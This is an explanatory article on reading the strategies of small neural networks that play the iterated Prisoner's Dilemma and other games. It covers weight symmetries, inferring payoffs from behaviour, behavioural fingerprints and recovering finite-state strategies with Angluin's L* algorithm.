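# Reading the strategies of small game-playing neural networks from their weights and hidden units

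## Small game-playing networks and what it means to understand one

A neural network is a function built from many small arithmetic steps, and its weights, a list of numbers, determine what it computes. A network with a few dozen units can play a repeated game well, taking information about past moves as input and producing the next move as output. Its strategy comes from a training procedure that searches for weights that score well, not from a programmer, and anything the network has learned about its opponents is stored in those weights without labels. Interpretability research tries to translate these numbers into a description that a person can read and check.

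### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A payoff matrix gives each player's reward for every combination. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the customary values, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
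| --- | --- | --- |
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) calls the four payoffs the temptation (5), the reward (3), the punishment (1) and the sucker payoff (0). The dilemma depends only on their order. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3.

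When the game is repeated, a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. A policy is a rule for choosing an action from what the player has observed so far. The tit-for-tat policy cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Grim cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the match. Pavlov cooperates in the first round, then cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if their moves differed. It therefore repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 and switches after a move that earned 1 or 0.

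Tit-for-tat became famous when it scored highest in both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts this history and the later doubts. No strategy is best against every set of opponents. Unconditional defection scores most against opponents that ignore what has happened so far, but it does badly if they all play grim. Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025) summarises simulations of over 195 strategies, in which many that had excelled under Axelrod's conditions failed against a wider variety of opponents. Harper and colleagues repeated a tournament among 176 strategies 50,000 times, and tit-for-tat never came first. It can't outscore its opponent in any match, because it never defects first. Good play depends on who else is playing, which is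 one reason to hope that a trained network's weights contain information about the opponents it met.

### How a network becomes a player

Hidden units sit between a network's input and its output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds up the results, plus a constant called the bias, which also counts as a weight. It then passes the sum through a simple function, often max(0, sum), which turns negative sums into zero. The output units compute weighted sums of the hidden units' values, and those sums determine the move.

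One way to give such a player a memory is to include facts about earlier rounds in its input. Harper and colleagues fed their networks seventeen facts about the match, including the opponent's first two moves, both players' last two moves, running totals of cooperation and defection, and the round number. Five hidden units were enough for good play. Because a person chose those facts, a reader of the weights knows beforehand what the network could be reacting to.

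A recurrent network has no such list. Its hidden units feed back into themselves, so their values after one round affect the next. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, used recurrent networks with 32 hidden units and 1,218 weights, 1,024 of which run from hidden unit to hidden unit. The input is only the opponent's last action and a flag for the first round. Any other information the policy needs to keep must be stored in the hidden units, and nobody has specified which unit stores what.

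Gradient training, one of several ways to set the weights, needs a target. In *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players*, Taiji and Ikegami trained a recurrent network after every round to predict the opponent's next move from the player's own last move. The error was the squared difference between predicted and actual moves, with older rounds discounted, usually by a factor of 0.9 per round. Back-propagation calculates how to change each weight to reduce that error and adjusts the weights accordingly. The player then tested every ten-move plan against the network's predictions and picked the one with the highest expected score. So the network is a model of the opponent, and the payoffs are used only in the search over plans.

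Reinforcement learning trains a network without target moves. The network plays and collects rewards, and the algorithm raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used version, also limits how far any one update can move the policy. Evolution is a cruder method. Harper and colleagues kept a population of 40 candidates, scored each against a large collection of opponents, retained the best ten and made altered copies of them, repeating this for 500 generations. In both procedures, payoffs determine which weights survive, but the network need not contain a copy of the payoffs.

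### A worked example with one hidden unit

A player with a single hidden unit is small enough to follow by hand. Write h(t) for the unit's activation, meaning the value it takes while the network runs, and start it at zero. After each round the unit updates by

h(t) = max(0, w·h(t−1) + x(t)),

where x(t) is 1 if the opponent has just defected and 0 otherwise. The network defects when 10h(t) − 5 is above zero, which is to say when h is above 0.5. Suppose the opponent defects in round 1 and cooperates ever after. The table shows the activation and the resulting move for three values of the weight w.

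| w | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1, defect | 0, cooperate | 0, cooperate | 0, cooperate |
| 0.6 | 1, defect | 0.6, defect | 0.36, cooperate | 0.216, cooperate |
| 1 | 1, defect | 1, defect | 1, defect | 1, defect |

With w = 0, the unit's value depends only on the last move, and the network plays tit-for-tat. With w = 1, the effect of past moves never fades, and the network plays grim. With w = 0.6, the effect fades gradually, so the network responds to one defection by defecting for two rounds and then cooperates again.

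That last policy looks like two-tits-for-tat, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* lists as defecting twice after a defection and otherwise cooperating. But the two policies differ after two defections in a row. The activation climbs to 1.6, then falls to 0.96, 0.576 and 0.346, so the network defects for three rounds after the opponent's second defection, while two-tits-for-tat would defect for two. After six or more consecutive defections by the opponent, the network defects for four rounds, which is the maximum because h can never reach 2.5. Someone who tested the network only with isolated defections would have mistaken it for two-tits-for-tat.

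Different values of the same weight can also produce identical play. Every w from 0 to one third gives exactly tit-for-tat on every possible history, because the leftover activation never exceeds 0.5 by itself. With w = 0.99, the network forgives only after 69 rounds of punishment, so it is indistinguishable from grim in any match of 70 rounds or fewer. A claim that two policies are the same therefore needs a stated match length or a proof that covers all lengths.

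All of the network's memory of its opponent passes through this one weight. The payoffs appear nowhere in the network, so it would play the same if the temptation payoff were raised from 5 to 50.

### Weights and activations

The weights stay fixed once training stops, while the activations change with every move. Chris Olah, who works on reverse-engineering neural networks, compares weights to a compiled program and activations to the contents of memory while it runs. He points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that a weight only describes how earlier activations affect later ones, so understanding it requires knowing what those activations stand for. In the example, 0.6 means "forget 40% per round" only because h is a record of defections. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that, unlike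 ordinary software, a network never had source code to recover, because training goes directly from an objective to weights.

Taiji and Ikegami studied their trained network's activations by running it on every possible sequence of eight moves and plotting the values of its units. For an opponent playing tit-for-tat, the points corresponded to the diagram of a two-state machine, which is a strategy written as a list of states, an action for each, and rules for moving between them.

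Recording a unit's activation does not settle how the network uses it. With w = 1, the activation h in the worked example is an exact count of the opponent's defections, reaching 7 after seven of them. But the decision depends only on whether h is above 0.5, so the player responds to seven defections just as it does to one. A researcher who recorded the unit would correctly find the number of defections, and might wrongly conclude that the player responds more strongly to repeated defections than to a first one.

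Nor does each unit have to hold one intelligible quantity. No value of w makes the one-unit network play Pavlov. Seen from the opponent's side, Pavlov defects exactly when the opponent has defected an odd number of times, so a second defection has to cancel the first. A network that keeps defecting after a single offence needs w of at least 1, and then a second offence only pushes h higher. Two units suffice:

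a(t) = max(0, a(t−1) − 2b(t−1) + x(t))

b(t) = max(0, a(t−1) − 2b(t−1) + x(t) − 1)

with both units starting at zero and the network defecting when a − 2b is above 0.5. The combination a − 2b switches between 0 and 1 at each defection and otherwise stays put. That combination is Pavlov's state, and neither unit holds it alone: a can be 0 or 2 when the network is about to cooperate. Olah regards the search for the right way to divide activations into separately understandable pieces as arguably the central task of the field. Here the task takes two lines of algebra. With 32 units and trained weights, there is no guarantee that the pieces will line up with units at all.

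### Three meanings of "transparent"

People who ask whether a network is transparent may want to do different things: predict what it will do, recover the procedure it follows, or identify which weights to change to alter a decision.

Anyone who has a network's weights can easily predict its next move by feeding in a history of play, without understanding why the network makes that move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Danielson studied computer programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read and execute one another. Such a program can predict its opponent's move by running the opponent, though two programs that each try to do the opposite of the other may loop forever and never move.

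Recovering the procedure means finding a shorter description that also holds for untested histories. For the network with w = 0.6, the description would be that it keeps a score of defections, shrinks that score by 40% each round, and defects while the score exceeds one half. This rule explains both the two-round and four-round punishments, which a table of observed moves would only list.

Knowing the network's procedure helps a designer find an edit that changes its decisions, but the designer still has to choose the values and check what else they affect. Suppose the designer wants the same network to punish an isolated defection for three rounds. Either raising w to 0.75 or changing the −5 in the output to −3, which lowers the threshold to 0.3, would work. The two edits have the same effect after an isolated defection but differ in other cases. After two defections in a row, the network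 with the larger w punishes for five more rounds, and the one with the lower threshold punishes for four.

Crayton gave a language model the weights of networks with 1,218 weights each and separately scored its ability to predict, describe and repair them. The model correctly listed a network's action after all fifteen opponent histories of up to three rounds in 34 of 36 replies, and recovered the state machine in 62 of 66. It repaired a planted fault in only 4 of 18. The repair figure comes from just six faulty networks, and the task also required the model to work out what good play would have been, so the drop doesn't measure the difficulty of editing alone. Still, the drop is too large to assume that a model that can predict or describe a network can also repair it.

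### Games with computable answers

Nobody knows the correct interpretation of most neural networks, so an appealing explanation of what a network does can go unchallenged because there is nothing to test it against. Small games help partly because they have few possible inputs. An opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma has two moves per round, so there are 2,046 possible sequences of the opponent's moves over one to ten rounds, and a computer can compare a proposed strategy with the network on all of them.

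The other is that the best policy is itself computable when the opponents are known and simple enough. Crayton defines the value of a policy against a population of opponents as

V = Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − δ) Σₜ δᵗ A[aₜ, oₜ],

where pᵢ is the probability of meeting opponent i, δ is the probability that the match continues after each round, t counts rounds from zero, and A is the player's payoff for its own action aₜ and the opponent's action oₜ. The factor 1 − δ puts the result on the scale of a single round's payoff.

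Suppose δ = 0.9, the payoffs are those above, and the opponent is equally likely to be a tit-for-tat player or an unconditional defector. The opponent's first move shows which type it is. After that, the best strategy is to cooperate with tit-for-tat and defect against the defector, so only the opening move remains to be decided.

| Opening move | Against tit-for-tat | Against the defector | Average |
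| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3.00 | 0.90 | 1.950 |
| Defect | 2.93 | 1.00 | 1.965 |

The optimal policy defects in round 1, then cooperates for good with an opponent who cooperated in that round, tolerating one round of retaliation. It isn't tit-for-tat, grim or Pavlov. Tit-for-tat earns 1.950 here, 0.015 less than the optimal policy. Exact calculation reveals this difference, but an experimenter who only sampled matches could easily miss it. The distinction also matters for interpretation, because a reader who expects a famous strategy may see one in a network that plays something slightly different.

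An optimal network's first move is also evidence about the opponents it was meant for, because opening with cooperation would have been better if tit-for-tat players had made up more than about 59% of the population. The payoffs are harder to infer. With everything else fixed, this policy is optimal for any temptation payoff between 4.7 and 5.7, so a network that plays it perfectly will make the same moves across that range.

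## What mathematics says the weights can and cannot reveal

A network's weights completely determine its policy, but many different sets of weights produce the same policy. Many different payoff matrices also make the same policy optimal.

### Many sets of weights for one policy

The order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. In the two-unit network that plays Pavlov, listing unit b before unit a would put most of the numbers in different places, but the network would make the same moves after every history. A network with 32 hidden units, the size Crayton used, has 32! orderings, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵. Each ordering gives a different list of weights unless two units are exact duplicates.

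Units that compute max(0, sum), called ReLU units, allow infinitely many further changes. Multiplying a unit's bias and all its incoming weights by a positive number c makes its activation c times larger, and dividing all its outgoing weights by c cancels the difference. For example, the one-unit player with w = 0.6 adds 1 to its activation after a defection and defects when 10h − 5 is above zero. With c = 20, it adds 20 and defects when 0.5h − 5 is above zero, but plays exactly as before.

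The 0.6 doesn't change because that weight leads both into and out of the same unit, so the two factors cancel. More generally, rescaling preserves the product of the weights around any loop of hidden units and along any path from an input or a bias to the output, but it can change the individual weights on a path. Units that use the hyperbolic tangent instead of ReLU can't be rescaled, but reversing the sign of everything entering and leaving such a unit doesn't affect play. A 32-unit network therefore has 2³² variants for each ordering of its units.

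A statement such as "the weight from unit 5 to unit 17 is large" therefore has no bearing on the policy by itself, because the unit numbers are arbitrary and, in a ReLU network, the size of the weight is too. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) groups all the weight settings that these transformations connect into one equivalence class. A claim about a network is sound only if it holds for the whole class.

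Comparing networks weight by weight fails for the same reason. Suppose two copies of the Pavlov network differ only in the order of their hidden units, with a first in one and b first in the other. Averaging their weights gives a network in which both units feed into the output with a weight of −0.5, and the output's bias is −0.5. Activations are never negative, so the output never rises above zero and the averaged network always cooperates. Han and colleagues describe Git Re-Basin, a method that reorders one network's units to match another's before merging the two.

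Networks can also share a policy without being relabelled copies of each other. Every w from 0 to one third gives tit-for-tat, but with w = 0 the hidden unit stores the last move, while with w = 0.3 it stores a fading record of defections, from which the output threshold extracts the last move. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard that separates these two cases: an interpretation must match the network's components as well as its outputs, and replacing a component with its interpreted counterpart must rarely change the result. "It copies the last move" correctly describes the policy of both networks, but it describes the hidden unit only in the network with w = 0.

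### What cooperation implies about the payoffs

If an observer sees a network cooperate with a tit-for-tat player round after round, and assumes that the network plays optimally, the observer can work out which payoffs would justify cooperating. Here T, R, P and S are the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker payoffs, and δ is the probability that the match continues.

Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the player's last move, so the player is only ever in one of two situations: tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, or it is about to defect. Some optimal plan always does the same thing in the same situation, which leaves three candidates from the start of the match. The player can cooperate forever, defect forever, or alternate between defecting and cooperating. On the scale of a single round's payoff, these plans are worth

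cooperate: R

defect: (1 − δ)T + δP

alternate: (T + δS) / (1 + δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as permanent defection when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), and at least as good as alternation when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, these thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3, so sustained cooperation is optimal only if δ is at least 2/3.

| δ | Cooperate | Defect | Alternate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
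| 0.2 | 3.00 | 4.20 | 4.17 |
| 0.6 | 3.00 | 2.60 | 3.13 |
| 0.9 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.63 |

At δ = 0.6, an analyst who compared cooperation only with permanent defection would wrongly conclude that cooperation is optimal.

This calculation concerns the best reply to one fixed opponent. Whether a population of tit-for-tat players can resist invaders is a different problem. Bendor and Swistak (1995) note conflicting claims about it in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, including Axelrod and Hamilton's conclusion that tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable.

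An observer can also work backwards from the network's behaviour to the payoffs, here with δ = 0.9. Adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes no optimal choice, so the observer can set R = 3 and S = 0 without loss of generality. Cooperation then implies that T ≤ 5.7 and T + 9P ≤ 30. Punishment payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5 can both satisfy these conditions. So can a temptation payoff of 2, which is less than the reward for mutual cooperation and means the game isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. The network's behaviour is therefore consistent with a large set of payoff matrices.

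Inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour, has general versions of this result. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that the rewards consistent with an observed optimal policy are exactly those that satisfy a set of linear constraints, which an observer can compute from the policy and the environment. Observing optimal policies in several environments narrows the possible rewards to those that satisfy every environment's constraints. Still, no behaviour can rule out the degenerate matrix in which all four payoffs are equal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a policy as optimal if it gives positive probability only to optimal actions, and with equal payoffs every action is optimal, so every policy is too.

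*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) traces the difficulty of inferring rewards to the need to separate immediate rewards from the value of future ones. It also proves that optimal policies under two different discount rates determine the rewards up to a constant. The theorem assumes a player that randomises and chooses better actions more often, so that its probabilities show how much better those actions are, whereas a deterministic network shows only which action is best.

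For deterministic players, the same strategy can be optimal across a range of continuation probabilities δ. With the standard payoffs, the best reply to tit-for-tat is permanent defection when δ is below 1/4, alternation between 1/4 and 2/3, and cooperation above 2/3. The lower threshold is (P − S)/(T − P) and the upper one is (T − R)/(R − S). An observer who located both thresholds and set R = 3 and S = 0 could solve two equations to recover T = 5 and P = 1 exactly. But this requires a family of optimal networks, each trained at a different δ, because a single network shows the best reply at only one δ.

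### Payoffs that training leaves in the weights

These limits apply to what an observer can infer from a policy. Weights also depend on training, and a simple enough learning rule can leave them with payoff information that never affects a move.

Metzler (2002), in *Neural Networks, Game Theory and Time Series Generation*, worked this out for single-layer networks playing zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each of the player's options has its own list of weights. The network receives a list of M random numbers, multiplies it by each option's weights, adds up the results, and plays the option whose sum is furthest from zero. With two options, the probability of playing option 1 is

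a₁ = (2/π) arctan(w₁/w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the lengths of the two weight lists, treated as vectors. Equal lengths give a probability of one half, and a ratio of about 1.73 gives two thirds. Doubling both lengths changes nothing.

After each round, the learning rule strengthens options that would have paid more than the chosen one and weakens those that would have paid less. For very large M, Metzler turned the rule into a differential equation:

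dw₁/dα = √(2/π) · η · (1 − w₁/√(w₁² + w₂²)) · (λ₁ − λ₂) + noise.

Here α is training time, η is the learning rate, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the expected payoffs of the two options against the opponent's current mix of moves. The noise term contains squared payoff differences. In matching pennies against an opponent who plays each side half the time, λ₁ equals λ₂ and only the noise term remains. The weights keep growing at a rate that depends on the size of the stakes, even though that size doesn't affect the best strategy.

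A variant of the network, whose inputs have a constant bias of size y, gives a more direct relation. Its learning rule adds each option's payoff to that option's weights, and the part of the weights that lies along the bias follows

dw̄/dα = ηyλ.

That part is therefore a running total of the option's expected payoff. If someone raised every payoff by 1, all the totals would grow faster by the same amount. The network would still make the same moves, so an opponent could not detect the change, although someone reading the weights could.

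Even here the payoff matrix can't be read off directly, because λ combines payoffs with the opponent's move frequencies. Against an opponent who plays two moves equally often, an option with a payoff of 4 against one move and 0 against the other builds up the same total as an option with a payoff of 2 against both. Separating payoffs from frequencies would require the weights from at least two training runs against opponents with different known frequencies, along with the learning rate, training time and starting weights. The relation holds only because this rule adds payoffs directly into a single layer. PPO compares each result with the expected result, which largely removes any constant common to all payoffs, and then spreads its adjustments over several layers.

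### When a compact network exists

A reader can find a short rule in the weights only if such a rule exists. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) worked in the opposite direction, building networks from rules. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 set every weight of ten game-playing networks without gradient descent or training data, though it could run code and solve a game offline. Separately written solvers then checked the results.

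The networks use a small vocabulary of ReLU gates. For inputs that are 0 or 1, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which makes it an "and" gate. Two ReLU stages give an "or" gate. A third kind of gate responds to one stored position and no other. A scoring layer then ranks the possible moves, giving each tactical condition a weight so large that no combination of less important conditions can outweigh it. Exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, takes two ReLU units:

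XOR(a, b) = max(0, a + b) − 2·max(0, a + b − 1).

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. The player to move loses, against best play, exactly when the exclusive-or of the pile sizes, taken digit by digit in binary, is zero. A network with 4,323 parameters uses this rule to choose its moves. Given piles of 3, 4 and 5, or 011, 100 and 101 in binary, it takes the exclusive-or of all three and gets 010, or 2, so the position is winning. It then takes the exclusive-or of each pile with 010 to find the size that would make the combined exclusive-or zero, and gets 1, 6 and 7. Piles can't grow, so a large penalty on illegal moves eliminates the 6 and the 7. The network therefore reduces the pile of 3 to 1, which is the only winning move. In an exhaustive check, it never lost from any of the 448 winning positions with piles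 of up to seven.

The first of Garrido Merchán's two formal results generalises this to games in which both players have the same moves available and the last to move wins. If small circuits can check whether a move is legal and whether it leaves the opponent in a lost position, then a network can play perfectly using computation proportional to the number of possible moves, however many positions there are. For Nim the saving is real but smaller than this suggests, because the number of moves grows too. Doubling the range of pile sizes from eight values to sixteen increases the number of positions from 512 to 4,096 and the number of candidate moves from 24 to 48.

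The other result concerns networks that combine a fixed list of conditions with a table of exceptions. A fixed list can only sort positions into a limited number of classes, and the network makes one default move in each class. Every position where the default is wrong needs its own entry in the table. The table must therefore grow with the game if the correct moves keep varying within classes. Six of the networks play perfectly, with tables of very different sizes:

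| Game | Positions | Exceptions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nim, three piles | 512 | 0 | 0% |
| Wythoff's game | 64 | 57 | 89% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 | 1.8% |
| Dots and Boxes, 2×2 | 4,095 | 556 | 13.6% |
| Connect Four, 4×5, three in a row | 104,399 | 751 | 0.72% |
| Othello, 4×4 (positions with a move) | 45,387 | 2,537 | 5.6% |

In the chess endgame of king and rook against king, the network found 84.9 per cent of the available mates in one move but won only 0.57 per cent of 3,000 full games against the most stubborn defence. With a queen in place of the rook, it found every mate in one and won 9.13 per cent. The rook network's moves brought mate closer in only 7 per cent of positions, far too few for a mate that can take sixteen moves.

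### Whether some optimal play has no short description

Garrido Merchán interprets the ladder as ranking games by how much of optimal play a fixed circuit can certify locally and how much must be stored in a table, position by position. A strong version of this interpretation implies that a perfect player of some games would contain no short rule.

Wythoff's game is the only game for which the paper claims to prove that the table must grow. Players remove objects from one of two piles, or the same number from both. The losing positions follow multiples of the golden ratio, which is irrational, and the paper argues that no fixed circuit of limited precision can reproduce them for piles of every size. But the networks only had to handle small piles, and a short rule exists for those. A position with piles a and b, where a ≤ b, is lost for the player to move exactly when 8b − 13a is between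 0 and 4 inclusive. The rule is correct for all piles up to 32 and first fails at piles of 20 and 33. Eight ReLU units can apply it to any position, so the 57 table entries weren't necessary. Larger piles need larger coefficients in place of 8 and 13, but not more units. Three of the other attempts at the same task also missed the short rule and concluded that a table was unavoidable, including for piles of up to 20.

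In the other games, the table's size depends partly on which model builds the network. Claude Opus 5's network, built from the same brief as Sonnet 5's, needed 367 exceptions for Dots and Boxes compared with 556 for Sonnet 5's, but both needed 751 for Connect Four. These counts are upper limits on the complexity of optimal play, as Garrido Merchán acknowledges.

Opus 5 also built a second version of each endgame network that stored the solved distance to mate for every position. Those versions force mate from all 175,168 rook positions and all 144,508 queen positions, within the theoretical limits of sixteen and ten moves. So a network that doesn't search ahead can represent perfect play, though these networks need a table as large as the game to do it. Nobody has shown that a much smaller network can't play perfectly. Chess manuals teach beginners a short procedure for mating with king and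 rook. It is rarely the fastest, but it suggests that a compact policy can win, even if no compact policy is optimal.

The paper's abstract attributes the failures to the lack of search, on the grounds that an opponent with the same evaluation and two plies of search (a ply is one player's move) wins every game. The experiments provide weaker evidence than the abstract claims. On full-sized Connect Four and Othello, the networks lost all 1,600 games to opponents that searched three or four plies, but these opponents used separately written evaluations, so search wasn't the only difference. Opus 5's Connect Four network still won about 27 per cent of its games against a four-ply search.

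A "short description" can mean a short program or a small circuit. A program that works backwards from every checkmate describes perfect endgame play in a page of code, but takes many steps to run. A feed-forward network has a fixed number of steps, so it may need a huge table to reproduce the program's results. The ladder is evidence about circuits that a builder can derive and that finish in a few steps, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of short description for optimal play.

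Repeated games are a more favourable case. If every possible opponent is a known deterministic finite-state machine, an optimal player only has to remember which opponents its observations haven't ruled out, and what state each of those is in. If the opponent is either tit-for-tat, which has two states, or unconditional defection, which has one, there are at most (2 + 1)(1 + 1) = 6 combinations, where each added 1 covers the case in which that opponent has been ruled out. Some optimal policy is therefore a small finite-state machine. This maximum grows quickly with the number of opponents, reaching 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for ten two-state machines, although many of those combinations may never occur in play.

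## Recovering a strategy by querying the network

Some optimal policies for repeated games are small finite-state machines. A tester may be able to recover one by playing against the network and recording its moves, without looking at any weights. Reordering or rescaling the hidden units does not affect this approach, because the network still makes the same moves. However, no tester can play every history, meaning every string of the opponent's moves. Below, C stands for cooperation and D for defection, so CCD means the opponent cooperated twice and then defected.

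### Behavioural fingerprints

Evolutionary experiments produce many players, and the same strategy can appear in many encodings. Ashlock and Kim compared players by their fingerprints, which depend only on behaviour. *The Parametrized Probabilistic Finite State Transducer Probe Game Player Fingerprint Model* (Tsang, 2010) describes their method. Each player plays against a noisy version of tit-for-tat, called the probe. The probe cooperates with probability 1 − y after the player cooperates and with probability x after the player defects, so it plays ordinary tit-for-tat when x = y = 0. The fingerprint is the player's long-run average score as a function of x and y.

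Tit-for-tat's own fingerprint is easy to derive. It copies the probe's last move and the probe responds to the copy, so each of the probe's moves depends on its own move two rounds earlier. The probe's long-run cooperation rate p must therefore satisfy p = (1 − y)p + x(1 − p), which gives p = x/(x + y). Odd and even rounds don't influence each other, so in the long run the two players' moves in any one round are independent. With the payoffs used earlier, tit-for-tat's average score is

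3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

A similar calculation for Pavlov gives the same score as tit-for-tat whenever x and y are equal, but usually a different one when they aren't:

| x | y | Tit-for-tat | Pavlov |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.56 | 2.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.89 | 2.05 |

Testing only equal values of x and y would never distinguish the two strategies, so a fingerprint covers the whole range of both. For most players, the practical method is to estimate the fingerprint from simulated matches. Axelrod's *Fingerprint*, a documentation page for the Axelrod library (an open-source collection of Prisoner's Dilemma strategies), suggests 50 rounds, two repetitions and steps of 0.01 for a useful plot, or about a million rounds in total. The library also offers a "transitive" fingerprint, which records how often a player cooperates in each round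 against 50 random opponents, each more cooperative than the last.

Strategies that play very differently can have the same long-run average. Fortress-2 follows the same rules as Pavlov but starts in the opposite state, so it defects until the opponent defects. After any given history, one of the two cooperates and the other defects. They still have the same Ashlock–Kim fingerprint, because the starting state does not affect the long-run average. Tsang's version separates them by weighting round n by (1 − α)αⁿ⁻¹, usually with α = 0.8, so that early rounds count. It also records the probability of each combination of moves instead of the score.

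A probe that reacts only to the last move still cannot distinguish some strategies. For example, suppose two players always cooperate except in round 4, when one defects after the history CCD and the other defects after CDC. The probe is equally likely to produce either history, so the two players have identical fingerprints. Tsang proved a general condition for when this happens.

Fingerprints are better for sorting strategies than for identifying one with certainty. Tsang counted 296 distinct strategies among the 512 two-state machines for the Prisoner's Dilemma, including those that need only one state. When later rounds carry most of the weight, the fingerprints of these strategies vary mainly along three dimensions: how much a strategy cooperates, how much it responds to the opponent, and whether it copies the opponent's move or does the opposite.

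### What tournaments revealed about trained networks

Harper and colleagues also studied their trained players' behaviour, using tournament scores and cooperation rates. They trained several kinds of player for the Axelrod library, so the neural networks can be compared with strategies that a person can read directly. The scores are averages per round, and "noise" means that each move had a 5 per cent chance of being flipped.

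| Trained player | No noise | 5% noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | 2.955 | outside the top 15 |
| State machine, 16 states | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| State machine, 16 states, trained with noise | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| Network, 5 hidden units | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| Network, 5 hidden units, trained with noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |

The lookup table has 64 entries, one for each combination of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. Twelve of the network's seventeen inputs encode the same six moves, and the other five are the running totals and the round number. The network therefore had all of the table's information, yet it scored slightly lower than the table without noise. With noise, the networks did better. Harper and colleagues suggest that accidental defections make the last two rounds hard to interpret, and that the networks and state machines capture something the table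 misses. The running totals are an obvious candidate, since one accident barely changes them. But the paper reports no experiment that removes inputs from a network, so it doesn't show which of the seventeen mattered.

The evidence that the first rounds matter comes mainly from the tables. Those that included one or more opening moves generally outperformed those that didn't. In the closest comparison, a table of cooperation probabilities based only on the previous round scored 2.901, and a similar one that also included the opponent's first move scored 2.912. Harper and colleagues conclude that "first impressions matter". For the networks, they point out only that a network can keep using the first moves throughout a match. For future work, they suggest a further test in which every strategy is forced to defect in round 1.

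Repeating the tournament 50,000 times averages out luck in the matches but not in training, so a gap of 0.04 between one trained table and one trained network could come from either the type of player or the training run. The researchers also did not look for the smallest network that would work, and they say that fewer hidden units and inputs may be enough.

Some later work avoids having to interpret a network by training a table instead. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (2025) stores each player's strategy as a table that gives the expected long-term payoff of each action after each sequence of recent joint moves. Training produced a strategy with two rounds of memory, called memory-two bilateral reciprocity, that outscored nearly all the strategies in the study. Anyone can look up the payoff estimates in such a table, but it grows fourfold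 with each additional round of memory.

### Angluin's algorithm, run on grim

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, reconstructs a finite-state machine exactly if a tester can answer two kinds of query about it. To answer a membership query, the tester plays a particular history and observes what the network does next. To answer an equivalence query, the tester must determine whether a proposed machine agrees with the network on every possible history and, if it doesn't, provide a history on which they differ, called a counterexample.

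L* groups histories into states. Two histories belong to the same state if the network would respond identically to everything that might follow them. The algorithm can't check everything that might follow, so it starts by comparing only the next move and adds more comparisons when needed.

Suppose the network plays grim. L* starts with the empty history, after which the network cooperates, and then tries each possible next move by the opponent. After C the network still cooperates, so L* provisionally treats C as the same state as the start. After D it defects, so D becomes a new state. L* then extends D with each possible move. The network defects after both DC and DD, so L* puts them in the same state as D.

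| Opponent's history | Network's next move | State |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | C | 1 |
| C | C | 1 |
| D | D | 2 |
| DC | D | 2 |
| DD | D | 2 |

Every extension now leads to a known state, so the machine is complete. It cooperates in state 1 until the opponent defects, then moves to state 2 and defects forever. This is the grim strategy. The procedure takes five membership queries and one equivalence query, which confirms the result.

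### A trigger that random testing misses

Another network might play tit-for-tat until the opponent has cooperated ten times in a row, and then defect for ever. The same five membership queries would produce C, C, D, C and D, so L* would propose tit-for-tat, which is consistent with every output so far.

L* then needs the equivalence query to return a counterexample, and CCCCCCCCCC is enough for it to learn the rest of the strategy. L* had not distinguished nine cooperations from an empty history, because the network cooperates after both, but one more cooperation sets off the trigger only after the nine. L* therefore starts to compare what the network does after an extra C, then after two extra Cs, and so on up to nine. It ends with twelve states: the start, one for an opponent who has just defected, nine that count consecutive cooperations, and one for permanent defection. By my count of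 the algorithm's table, this takes 142 different membership queries.

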